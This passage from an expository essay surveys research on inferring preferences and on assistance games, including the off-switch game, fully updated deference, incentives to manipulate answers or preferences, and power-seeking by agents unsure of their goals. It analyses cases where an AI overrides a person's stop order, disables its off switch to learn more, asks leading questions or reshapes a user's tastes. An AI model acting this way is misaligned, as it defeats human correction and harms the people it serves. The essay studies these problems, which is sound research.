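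Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine a person's preferences. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which here means the process, including any biases, that turns R into a policy. We observe only the policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because we can always suppose that the person would behave the same way whatever she wanted.

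If the client books plan C, she may want C and choose well, she may hate C and always pick what she likes least, or she may want nothing and book C out of habit. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever she does next. Even if she tells us that she wanted C, her saying so is more behaviour, and we have to assume that she is sincere.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any full explanation of a person's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce her policy. Three absurd explanations contain hardly anything more:

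| Reward function | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | She follows this policy whatever the rewards are |
| 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

These are therefore among the simplest explanations. A sensible explanation also has an opposite, in which we reverse the sign of every reward and suppose that she pursues the reverse of her reward function. The two are about equally simple, so we can't choose between them by preferring simplicity.

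Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment they cite, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. All of these results depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore have to assume a "reasonable" language, which seems a modest assumption because the operations they need are so basic.

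People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and weaknesses every day, and often agree. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, they can because they share assumptions about what people tend to want and which mistakes they tend to make. A planner needs such assumptions too. For example, its designer might assume that the client chooses well when a choice is easy and she has time to think, and use those choices to interpret her others. The designer can defend this assumption but can't derive it from the booking records.

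In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn how a person chooses and what her reward function is in separate steps, but they ran into significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate.

### Forced comparisons

A planner can also mistake rational choices for errors. Suppose the client cares about both speed and cost but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. If she has to choose between A and C in a survey, she may settle on a weight, then pick a slightly different one next time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an observer who assumes a single utility function will take her for someone who errs at random, although she is fully rational.

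Suppose her weight on speed follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Plan A is worth 10 times the weight and C is worth 6, so she picks C over A whenever the weight is below 0.6, which is about 84% of the time. She always picks C over D. At her average weight, C is one point better than both A and D, so a model with the same amount of noise in every comparison would wrongly predict equal error rates for the two pairs.

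An uneven pattern of reversals is therefore a clue, but not proof, that the client is facing a trade-off. A person with complete preferences might also find two similar trains easier to compare than a train and a flight.

Benavoli and colleagues complain that developers of language models collect most of their preference data by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them reply that they can't compare the two. They call this procedure flawed from the start. That seems too strong, because forced choices do carry information. In the example, they would reveal the client's average weight fairly well, but the developer wouldn't learn that she accepts a range of trade-offs rather than just one. A planner trained on her answers would then treat a hard choice as an easy one that people often get wrong.

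The proposed remedy is to let people keep both options, so that the planner learns from sets of choices instead of single winners. If the client keeps both A and B, at least one candidate function must favour A and another must favour B. If she keeps only C from C and D, no function in her set favours D. In a simulation with 100 such choices among 60 options, a program using this method recovered two utility functions that led to the same choices as the two hidden ones. It could recover only the order in which each function ranks the options, so it doesn't solve the problem of putting the two functions on a common scale.

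Someone may also keep both options because they are too close for her to tell apart. Benavoli and colleagues model this with a single utility function and a threshold, where she keeps both options whenever their utilities differ by no more than the threshold. The two explanations can lead to different choices. Suppose we add plan F, a still worse train that scores 4 for both speed and cost. The client prefers C to D and D to F, but can't rank A against any of the three. The threshold model can't explain this. The utilities of C and D would have to differ by more than the threshold, as would those of D and F, so C and F would be more than two thresholds apart and A couldn't be within one threshold of both. A designer who allows "can't compare" as an answer could look for such patterns to find out which explanation fits the client.

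### Pooling people with different aims

Developers usually pool many people's answers and fit one utility function to them with the paired-comparison formula. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if the people want different things and the data don't record who wants what, the fitted function ranks options by their *Borda count*. This is a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the options, and an option gets one point for every option that a voter places below it.

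If the data contain every pair equally often, the best-fitting utilities are those that predict each option's actual number of wins. Raising an option's utility raises its predicted wins against every rival, so an option with more wins gets a higher utility.

Suppose 65% of an agency's clients care only about speed and 35% only about cost, and they all answer without error:

| Plan | Average utility | Average wins | Average wins if D is not in the data |
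|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 1.95 | 1.30 |
| B | 3.5 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| C | 6.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| D | 5.0 | 1.00 | – |

The fitted function ranks C first, although A has the higher average if we measure both groups on the same scale. It also ranks B above D, because it counts each win the same however much the client cares. If the developer removes D from the data, A moves ahead of C, even though no client would ever choose D over C. This happens because including D gives C an extra win from every client, but gives A an extra win only from the clients who care about speed.

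A Borda count is a respectable voting method, and an agency that has to offer everybody the same plan might choose it deliberately. But a developer who fits a single function may not realise that they are combining votes, and may read the result as what a typical client wants. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of scores for each option instead of one number, so that disagreement remains visible. A personal assistant can do better by keeping a separate record for each client.

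### Is there a utility function to find?

All these methods assume that the person's choices come from one or more utility functions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the idea that an AI system should aim to satisfy preferences of this kind. It argues that utility functions leave out much of what people mean when they call something kind or fair, and that people may have values that can't be compared on a single scale. It proposes that a system should instead follow standards that suit its role, such as assistant, and that the people it affects could agree on.

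In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that basic values such as liberty, equality and mercy can conflict with no correct way to weigh them. If Berlin is right, no single utility function can represent human values completely, and better data won't reveal the right weights. On this view, anyone who assumes that a utility function exists and estimates it from behaviour is only presenting a moral judgement as a technical one.

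The best reply is that a planner can learn a set of utility functions instead of a single one, as Benavoli and colleagues do, and leave some options unranked. Spizzirri anticipates this and objects that it only postpones the problem. The planner still has to act, so it must use a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a person every time. His example is a content moderation system that has to balance free expression against safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy.

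But the planner can choose arbitrarily between A and B without assuming that one is better or that speed and cost have a common measure. The set of functions still rules out D, and the planner can save its questions for choices that matter. This reply works well for a client with a few trips a year. It works less well for content moderation, where a system makes millions of decisions. If the system resolves most conflicts in favour of safety, it has in effect adopted a weighting, and the people affected may reasonably want a say in it.

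The reply also doesn't answer part of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection. A larger set of utility functions can represent conflicting values, but it can't establish that satisfying someone's preferences is the right aim. A client who books a red-eye flight before every important meeting may reveal a consistent preference for saving money, and a good travel agent might still warn her against it. To know when such a warning is welcome, an assistant needs to know what people expect of travel agents, which her past bookings don't show.

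For narrow tasks, the disagreement may have few practical consequences. Spizzirri thinks a fixed objective is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor, and his main objection is to systems that act much more independently. A travel assistant that infers a client's tastes from her bookings can treat the result as a working model and test it on trips it left out of the data. If the model predicts those trips well, it is useful for planning the next one, whether or not it describes anything in her mind.

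## Acting for someone whose wishes are still uncertain

An assistant that infers a client's tastes from her past bookings treats her as if she booked with nobody watching. Once she knows that the assistant is learning from her, she may explain what she is doing, or book a slightly worse trip because it makes her tastes clearer. The assistant can also ask questions, wait, or reserve something refundable while it finds out more. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model the behaviour of both parties together, in what researchers now call an *assistance game*.

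The game adds a second player to a Markov decision process. At each step, the person and the machine both see the current state and choose an action, and their actions determine the probability of each next state. The reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), depends on the state, both actions and a parameter θ. The person knows θ, but the machine starts with only a prior over its possible values. Both players receive the same reward, so their goals can't conflict. If the machine sees her make coffee every morning, it should learn to help her get coffee rather than to get coffee for itself.

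In one special case, the person and the machine interact for a while, and then the machine acts alone. It gets no more evidence after that, so it does best by maximising the average reward function under its posterior. But even here, the person's best demonstration isn't always what she would do on her own.

Suppose a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she would make two staples if she were working alone. But if the robot sees her make two staples, it will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Counting her items and the robot's, starting with two staples yields 92(1 − θ), starting with two paperclips yields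 92θ, and starting with one of each yields 51. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation, where a person steered a robot around a grid before the robot had to navigate it alone. An expert who only wanted reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teacher also visited another good area. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better after the teacher's demonstrations than after the expert's.

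Finding the best pair of policies takes a lot of computation. The problem reduces to a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which a single planner can see all of the state except θ. The best policies depend only on the visible state and the machine's posterior over θ, but at every step the planner has to specify what the person would do for each possible θ. With three actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the person has full information. Its method also allows for people who aren't perfectly rational. In the larger games it could solve, the person acted to teach the machine, the machine interpreted her actions as teaching, and she got more of what she wanted.

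These solutions assume that the person and the machine can agree on their policies in advance, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow the agreed policy.

### Why an uncertain machine might accept an off switch

A machine that is sure of its objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve anything afterwards. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about the objective changes this. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose utility to a person is U. It can act at once, without consulting her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer to her by announcing the action and letting her either allow it or switch the robot off.

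Suppose the robot thinks U is equally likely to be 10 or −8, and the person knows which:

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth 10 | If it is worth −8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Deferring is worth 4 points more than the next best choice. In general, if the person always chooses correctly, the advantage of deferring is

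E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be either above or below zero. It is the value of information again, with the person's decision taking the place of an answer to a question. The robot benefits only because her decision depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, whatever U was, waiting would be worth 0.5, and the robot would do better to act at once.

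People make mistakes, however. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth

0.5 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.5 × e × 8 = 5 − 9e

This is more than the 1 point for acting at once as long as e is below 4/9. A robot this uncertain should therefore defer even to a fairly unreliable supervisor. A robot that knows exactly what the person wants gains nothing by deferring and loses whenever she errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

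They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its incentive to defer is

σ² × S − |μ| × C

S measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U, averaged over the robot's beliefs. C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on U, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. If the person never errs and the mean is 1, the incentive is about 0.40 when σ is 2 but only 0.08 when σ is 1.

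A designer might try to keep a robot deferential by exaggerating its uncertainty. In simulations, this strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced for the person, because a robot that ignores good evidence makes worse proposals. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Learning from choices, then deferring

The original game leaves out how the robot learns about the person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast it as a standard game of incomplete information, in which chance determines the action's utility. Benavoli and colleagues object that in this version the robot still doesn't learn the person's preferences, and that an irrational person unrealistically minimises her own utility.

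In one version of this problem, a person first sends a robot a record of her choices. From this, the robot estimates her utility function and finds a new option that might improve on her current one. It can then carry out the change, do nothing or defer to her. If she never errs, deferring is at least as good as the other two options. If she sometimes errs and the robot is certain of her utilities, deferring is never optimal. If she sometimes errs and the robot is uncertain, the best choice depends on how large her errors are compared with its uncertainty.

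In 1,000 simulations, a robot received 30 noisy choices. Robots that kept only a single best estimate of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that kept a posterior distribution over utility functions sometimes did, even when they calculated it only roughly. So a developer who wants a system to defer has to make it represent its uncertainty as well as its best guess.

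The time that messages take also affects the robot's incentives. If deferring takes any of the person's time, a robot that is sure of her preferences won't defer, even if she never errs. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a person who values her role as supervisor shouldn't penalise the robot for sending messages. But a robot can also send too many. If it suggests the plan a client is most likely to accept, rather than the one that is best for her, it may offer a client who cares about speed plan C in place of D, and only later plan A. Benavoli and colleagues call this the "corporate" strategy and note that companies that charge by use profit from the extra messages.

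### Does deference fade as the machine learns?

In the example with 10 and −8, let p be the robot's probability that the action is worth 10, and suppose the person errs 10% of the time. By deferring, the robot avoids a loss of 8 with probability 0.9(1 − p) and misses a gain of 10 with probability 0.1p. Deferring is therefore better than acting at once when

7.2(1 − p) > p

which holds if p is below about 0.88. A robot that studies the person for long enough may pass this threshold and stop deferring, even though she is as reliable as before.

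Suppose p has reached 0.95 and the person orders the robot to stop. By Bayes' rule, her order lowers p only to about 0.68. Acting still has an expected utility of about 4.2, so the robot concludes that she has probably made a mistake and goes ahead. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. The robot treats her order as evidence, and once it has updated on it, it has no further reason to obey her.

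The problem can arise before the robot is confident. By its own estimate, a robot that hears the person's opinion and then decides for itself always does at least as well as one that has to obey. The robot may also have better evidence than her decision. Suppose p is 0.5, and the robot can either defer to her or disable the switch and read her diary, which would give it the right answer 95% of the time. Deferring is worth 4.1 and reading the diary 4.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the off switch is the only source of information about the objective in their game, and that a robot with other sources may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn more and then decide.

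Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both papers on these games, has replied that a machine that has really learned what people want no longer needs correcting. On this view, the danger is a machine that becomes certain too soon, so its designer should give it a broad prior that doesn't rule out the truth. The example supports part of this reply, since acting at once is worth 9.1 and deferring 8.5 when p is 0.95. If the robot's probabilities are accurate, people do better on average in this case when it overrides them.

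The robot's probabilities may be inaccurate, though. Ryan Carey showed in 2018, using small examples, that errors in how designers set up the possible reward functions can remove a machine's incentive to follow shutdown commands. Suppose a client is afraid of flying, but her employer booked flights for all her past trips. If none of the assistant's candidate functions includes such a fear, it may assign a 95% probability to her wanting another flight and treat her cancellation as a mistake. The incentive can therefore disappear when the machine's model of the person is wrong, which is when an off switch is most useful.

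A broader prior helps only with possibilities the designer can describe, so I don't think we should rely on uncertainty alone to keep a powerful system under control. The preference gaps and priority rules for shutdown discussed earlier are attractive partly because they depend less on the machine's estimate of what the person wants.

### What the guarantee assumes

In 2025, the philosopher Sven Neth gave two further reasons why a machine might not defer. First, it might not value learning. The theorem that free information never lowers expected utility assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and a machine might not do both. Second, even a machine that values learning might doubt that deferring will teach it the person's real preferences.

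The first of these makes no difference if the person is certain to choose correctly. Deferring then gives the larger of U and 0, whatever the value of U, so the robot can conclude by dominance alone that no alternative is better. If she might choose wrongly, neither deferring nor acting dominates the other, and the robot's choice depends on its decision rule.

Even a person who reasons perfectly may know less than the machine. Garber and colleagues study this case in their *partially observable off-switch game*. Suppose the travel assistant has read a strike notice that the client hasn't seen. It knows that an expensive rebooking will save her trip, but she would see only an unexplained charge and cancel it. If the assistant can't tell her about the strike, the best policy for the pair may be to have it rebook without asking whenever it has seen such a notice. The assistant then bypasses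 her even though they want the same thing and neither has made a mistake.

Garber and colleagues find that better communication never reduces the payoff that the human and the machine can achieve together. But adding a limited communication channel can make the machine defer to the human less often. A designer who values human control for its own sake therefore can't assume that improving the machine's performance will preserve that control.

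### Assistance games in practice

Researchers had applied assistance games only to simple problems until Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues introduced AssistanceZero in 2025. Their assistant helps a user build a house in the video game Minecraft. The user knows which house she wants, and the assistant adds blocks while working out her goal from what she builds. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far too many to store a probability for each. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network in AssistanceZero also predicts the user's actions and the rewards, so the program can plan while the goal is uncertain.

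The assistant did better than assistants trained by reinforcement learning without such planning, and better than assistants trained to imitate people. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant for a complicated task, but the study didn't test whether the assistant would accept being switched off.

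Laidlaw and colleagues do not prove that their assistant plays as well as possible. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides guarantees for a simpler game that a person and an assistant repeat many times. In each round, the person has a preference that only she can see and takes an action. The assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. They start with no shared language, so they have to learn what her actions will mean.

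A policy for the assistant is like a menu, since it assigns a response to each action the person might take. With ten actions and four responses, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible menus. The problem is manageable because adding an item helps less when the menu is already good. In the four-plan example, adding plan A to an empty menu gains 10 points for a client who cares about speed, but only 4 if the menu already contains C. Mathematicians call this property *submodularity*, and it allows fast algorithms to find good menus without checking them all, but they can miss the best one. For example, an assistant that adds one plan at a time would start with C, which is not in the best pair of plans.

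Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the players' total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. Their algorithms guarantee only a share that approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's total. They prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share in general, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

Over T rounds, the total shortfall from the 63% benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code the person can use to tell the assistant to change its policy, the total shortfall grows roughly as T^(1/2), and halving the average takes only about four times as many rounds. The assistant's algorithm requires little information about the game, but the person also has to follow a demanding algorithm. The results therefore show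 what two well-designed players could achieve and don't establish how well an assistant would do with an ordinary user.

### Reading an action as a signal

A single action sometimes reveals the person's goal. In the main example of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The goal is either the side shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or the tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person places her block first.

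Suppose the robot assumes that she acts as she would if she were alone, and starts with a 20% probability for the side shape. If she wants that shape, she has to place her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, either place is equally good, so she picks the side half the time. When she places a block at the side, the robot's probability for the side shape rises only to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

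The robot therefore puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she places her block on top, it puts its own at the side, which also completes the tall shape. A person who wants the side shape can do nothing to get it. Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an *inference ceiling*. It affects any robot of this kind that initially gives the side shape a probability below 1/3, however rational it assumes the person is.

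A robot that expects her to choose with its response in mind can do better. If she wanted the tall shape, she would place her block on top, because that rules out the side shape and makes the robot less likely to make a mistake. So if she places it at the side, she must want the side shape. When the robot interprets her choice this way, she can get either shape, whatever the robot believed beforehand.

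Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies when every goal has an action that signals it unambiguously and leaves the team no worse off. Their algorithm checks these conditions and finds the policies in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions the person can take times the number the robot can take. They have tested it only by calculation on the block example, and the theorem describes the limit of perfect rationality.

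The result also depends on whether the person actually signals. If she doesn't, and wants the tall shape 80% of the time, the robot that reads signals builds the right shape in only 60% of cases, because it misreads her half the time when she wants the tall one. The robot that ignores signals always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time. If she does signal, the robot that reads signals is always right. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge earlier concerns about this kind of sensitivity, but argue that a robot that responds to signals at least gives people more control. That seems right for someone who uses the same robot every day and can learn how it interprets her. Someone new to the robot may be better off with one that ignores signals, or one that asks.

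### Incentives to influence the answer

A machine that can change what a person does may also be able to change what it learns about her. It could ask leading questions, wait until she is tired, or consult whichever of several people will give the most convenient answer. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) examines when a machine would have a reason to do this.

His example is a machine that assigns equal probability to two possible jobs, baking cakes and killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth one point if the job requires it. Before acting, the machine can ask which job is right. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for an average of 1.5 points. If it asks, it will bake one cake or cause three deaths, depending on the answer. A badly designed machine scores both outcomes by its present, evenly split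 values, so one cake counts as 0.5 and three deaths as 1.5. Asking then averages 1 point, and the machine doesn't ask. If it instead scores each outcome by the answer it will have received, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 points, and it asks.

That correction isn't enough if the machine can predict the answer. Suppose it knows that its programmers will say "cake", but its values stay evenly split until it hears them say so. It expects 1 point from asking and 1.5 from not asking, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls *conservation of expected ethics*. The machine's current probability for each candidate utility function must equal its expected future probability, whatever it does. If it knows what its programmers will say, it must therefore already have the values it would have after hearing them.

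The equality also has to hold given any fact about the world. Suppose the machine can make three of the easy thing or one of the hard thing, and it expects to learn that the hard thing is right. If it doesn't yet know which is hard, "cake" and "death" each keep an average probability of one half, so the simpler rule is satisfied. But the machine would still prefer not to listen, because listening would mean making one thing instead of three.

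This difference affects which question the travel assistant prefers to ask. Suppose plan B has sold out. The best remaining plan for a client who cares about speed is A, worth 10 points, and the best for one who cares about cost is C, worth 6. If the assistant asks an honest question, it gets 8 points on average. A leading question always gets the answer "speed". An assistant programmed to take the client's answer as the truth expects 10 points from the leading question, so it prefers that one. An assistant that uses Bayes' rule and understands how the question works knows it would learn nothing from the answer. After the leading question it would book C and get 6 points, so it prefers the honest question.

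Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that satisfies the full rule, so he also proposes a cruder method called *indifference*. When the agent switches from one utility function to another, it receives a constant that makes up for the difference in expected utility. If its expected utility is 10 under the old function and 6 under the new one, the constant is 4. The total is 10 either way, so the agent gains nothing by blocking the switch or causing it.

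Indifference creates problems of its own. As Armstrong notes, the machine has no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its values, and it might build other machines that lack one. It would also sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain in what it values now. An assistant that currently cares only about speed would spend the client's whole budget to save a minute, even if it knew that tomorrow it would be told to care about cost.

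### Preferences that the machine can change

So far the client's preferences have been fixed or have varied independently of what the assistant does. In the original assistance game, θ never changes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let it change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be set before play begins. They prove fundamental limits on what the players can learn if preferences can respond adversarially to earlier rounds.

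People's preferences change with experience, including their experience of an assistant. Suppose plan B is still unavailable, and a client who cares about cost will take three trips. If the assistant books C each time, she gets 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 points. Now suppose that taking the flight once would make her care only about speed. If the assistant books the flight every time, she gets 0 points for the first trip and 10 for each of the others by her new preferences, for a total of 20. An assistant that judges each trip by her preferences at the time will therefore book three flights and change her tastes, even though all three are worth nothing by her original preferences.

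Judging everything by her original preferences would prevent this, but it would also penalize changes she would welcome, such as learning to enjoy long train journeys. Judging by her final preferences would reward the assistant for making her easy to please.

In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied AI systems that can influence the preferences they are meant to serve. They used Markov decision processes in which the reward function can change and the system can affect how it changes. They found that methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. They also compared eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences change, and found that each one either allowed undesirable influence or made the system too cautious.

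Limiting how far ahead a system plans sometimes helps. An assistant that considers only the next trip would book C for the client who cares about cost, because it gains nothing from what she will want later. But it would never try an unfamiliar plan to learn her tastes, or reserve anything for a decision she has yet to make.

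## Preparing for an objective that will be known later

In one version of the four-plan example, the client will care only about speed if her employer pays for the trip and only about cost if it doesn't, and she won't know which until Friday. The assistant has to make its reservations on Wednesday, so asking her won't help. But if the fares are refundable, it can reserve more than one plan and keep whichever suits her on Friday.

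Economists call such a set of options a *menu*. Koopmans (1962), in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, raised the problem of how to describe people whose later preferences aren't settled yet. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, solved it by looking at how they choose between menus. An agent that is unsure of its future tastes values a menu at the expected utility of the best item in it, which is also how the assistant valued a set of plans to offer the client. If the employer is equally likely to pay or not, the menus are worth:

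| Plans held until Friday | Average value | Value in the worse case |
|---|---|---|
| C | 6 | 6 |
| A and C | 8 | 6 |
| B and C | 8 | 6 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 |
| A, B and C | 10 | 10 |

The assistant should therefore pay up to 4 points in reservation fees to hold A and B instead of C.

Someone who already knows her tastes never values two menus combined more than the better of the two, because her favourite is in one of them. Someone unsure of her future tastes may. For example, a menu with only A and a menu with only B may each be worth 5 to her, while a menu with both is worth 10. Kreps replaced the rule for known tastes with two weaker ones. A menu must be at least as good as any part of it, and if adding some options to a menu adds no value, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first must add none either. If an agent can rank all menus drawn from a finite set of options, and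 its ranking obeys both rules, it chooses as if it were uncertain about its future tastes and valued each menu at the expected utility of whichever item turns out best.

But an agent can like large menus without averaging. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, prove that the first rule alone also fits an extreme pessimist, who values each menu by the value of its best item under the least favorable taste. The last column of the table shows this pessimist's values. She breaks Kreps's second rule, because adding A to a menu of only C gains her nothing, but adding A to a menu of B and C gains her 4 points.

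Choices between menus also don't reveal how likely the agent thinks each taste is. A menu's value depends only on the products of probabilities and utilities, so it stays the same if we raise the probability of u1 from 1/2 to 3/4 and multiply u1 by 2/3, while halving the probability of u2 and doubling u2. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, separates probabilities from utilities by letting preferences between menus depend on events that an observer can also see. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, separate them by combining the choice of menu with the later choice from it. If the client held the flight and the coach in case the employer paid, the share of trips on which she ends up flying shows how often she wanted to. The same comparison can reveal a taste she overlooked. If a client never pays to keep a sleeper train on her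 menu but often takes it when it is there, she failed to foresee that she would want it.

### What an extra option is worth

The four plans have known scores under two known candidates, but an agent may know much less about its future tastes. Suppose the utility of each outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. If the agent has to choose before learning more, every outcome has an expected utility of 1/2, so all its options tie and adding more doesn't raise the expected utility it can get.

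If it learns the utilities before its final choice, extra options have value. The best of n outcomes is worth less than t only if all n are, which has probability tⁿ. The average value of the best is therefore

1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

Menus of one, two and three outcomes are worth 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The agent will even take risks to get a larger menu. Say it has a menu of two for certain and can gamble on a menu of three, with a probability p of being left with one. The gamble is worth

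(1 − p) × 3/4 + p × 1/2 = 3/4 − p/4

which is more than 2/3 as long as p is below 1/3.

The incentive to add outcomes weakens quickly as the menu grows. The second outcome adds 1/6 to the menu's value, the third adds 1/12 and the eleventh adds less than 0.01. An agent with ten outcomes would accept at most about a 1.8% risk of being left with only one to get an eleventh. It would accept a risk of about 17% to get a hundred in total.

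These figures also depend on the distribution of utilities. Suppose each outcome independently has a 1% chance of being worth 1 to an agent and is otherwise worth nothing. Each extra outcome then raises the chance that at least one is worth 1 by nearly one percentage point, and the agent would accept a risk of nearly 50% to go from two outcomes to three. An agent that is easier to please, with a 99% chance of valuing each outcome at 1, would accept a risk of only about 1%. Both agents are equally ignorant of *which* outcomes they will like. If the extra outcome is a train that leaves five minutes after one already available, its utility isn't independent of the others, and it adds almost nothing for any agent.

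### Would an agent without a goal gather power?

Some AI safety writers expect an agent that doesn't know its goal to collect resources or power, since these are useful for almost any goal. One proposed model of such an agent has the utility function Xv, where v is an ordinary quantity, such as the number of paperclips in the world, and X is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent will learn X tomorrow.

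Adding five paperclips today would gain the agent 5 points if X is +1 and lose it 5 if X is −1, so it has no reason to add them. But if it will be able to raise or lower v by 10 tomorrow, it expects to gain 10 points whichever value X takes. If it spends today acquiring machines that can raise or lower v by 30, it expects to gain 30, so it does nothing today but prepare. The idea was intended as a way to penalise an ordinary agent for whatever would also make it a good resource gatherer, so that it would pursue its goal without accumulating more than it needed.

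What counts as a resource still depends on v. If a committee decides how many paperclips there will be, the agent's top priority is to chair it. A more general model would make the agent equally ignorant about every quantity, with v and −v always equally likely. One critic replied that such complete ignorance isn't a usable prior, and that an agent with a proper prior will average over its possible utility functions and take the action with the highest average utility. The critic is right that the prior matters. If X has a 90% chance of being +1, adding five paperclips today is worth 4 points, so the agent has a reason to add them now as well as prepare. But the critic's averaging covers only an agent that learns nothing before it acts. If X stays hidden, an agent that finds both values equally likely is indifferent to everything, including resources. It gathers resources only because it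 expects to learn X while it can still act.

According to a more sweeping argument, it is rational for any intelligent agent to seek power by default. An agent that doesn't know of any goal can't rule out that it has one, so it should prepare for any goal, which means seeking power. If this were right, it would refute the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an agent can have almost any level of intelligence together with almost any final goal.

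The weak step in the argument is the one from "I may have a goal" to "I ought to prepare for it." An agent will prepare only if it already cares about satisfying goals it may turn out to have, and critics pointed out that logic does not require it to care. The argument's defender answered that indifference would be justified only if the agent were certain that it would never care about anything. This reply seems to confuse an agent that is unsure of its utility function with one that has none. An agent that is unsure can average over the possible utility functions, but if it has none, power is worth no more to it than anything else.

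Preparation can also defeat some goals, such as the objectors' examples, "do minimal work" and "use minimum resources". For an agent whose utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, going from a menu of two outcomes to a menu of three adds 1/12 to expected utility. If there is a probability q that its goal will be to use as little as possible, and preparing would then lower its utility by 1, it should prepare only if q is below 1/13. The defender also appealed to the chance of an outcome with infinite utility, which would outweigh everything else however improbable it was. But an agent that takes such outcomes seriously must also consider infinite losses, which may count against seeking power as easily as for it.

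An agent that does not yet know its goal therefore has reason to gather resources if it will learn the goal in time to use them, already counts that future goal as its own, and can gather them without much risk to the goals it finds likely. The travel assistant meets these conditions on Wednesday, but it follows only that it should hold two refundable fares.

### When only the observer is ignorant

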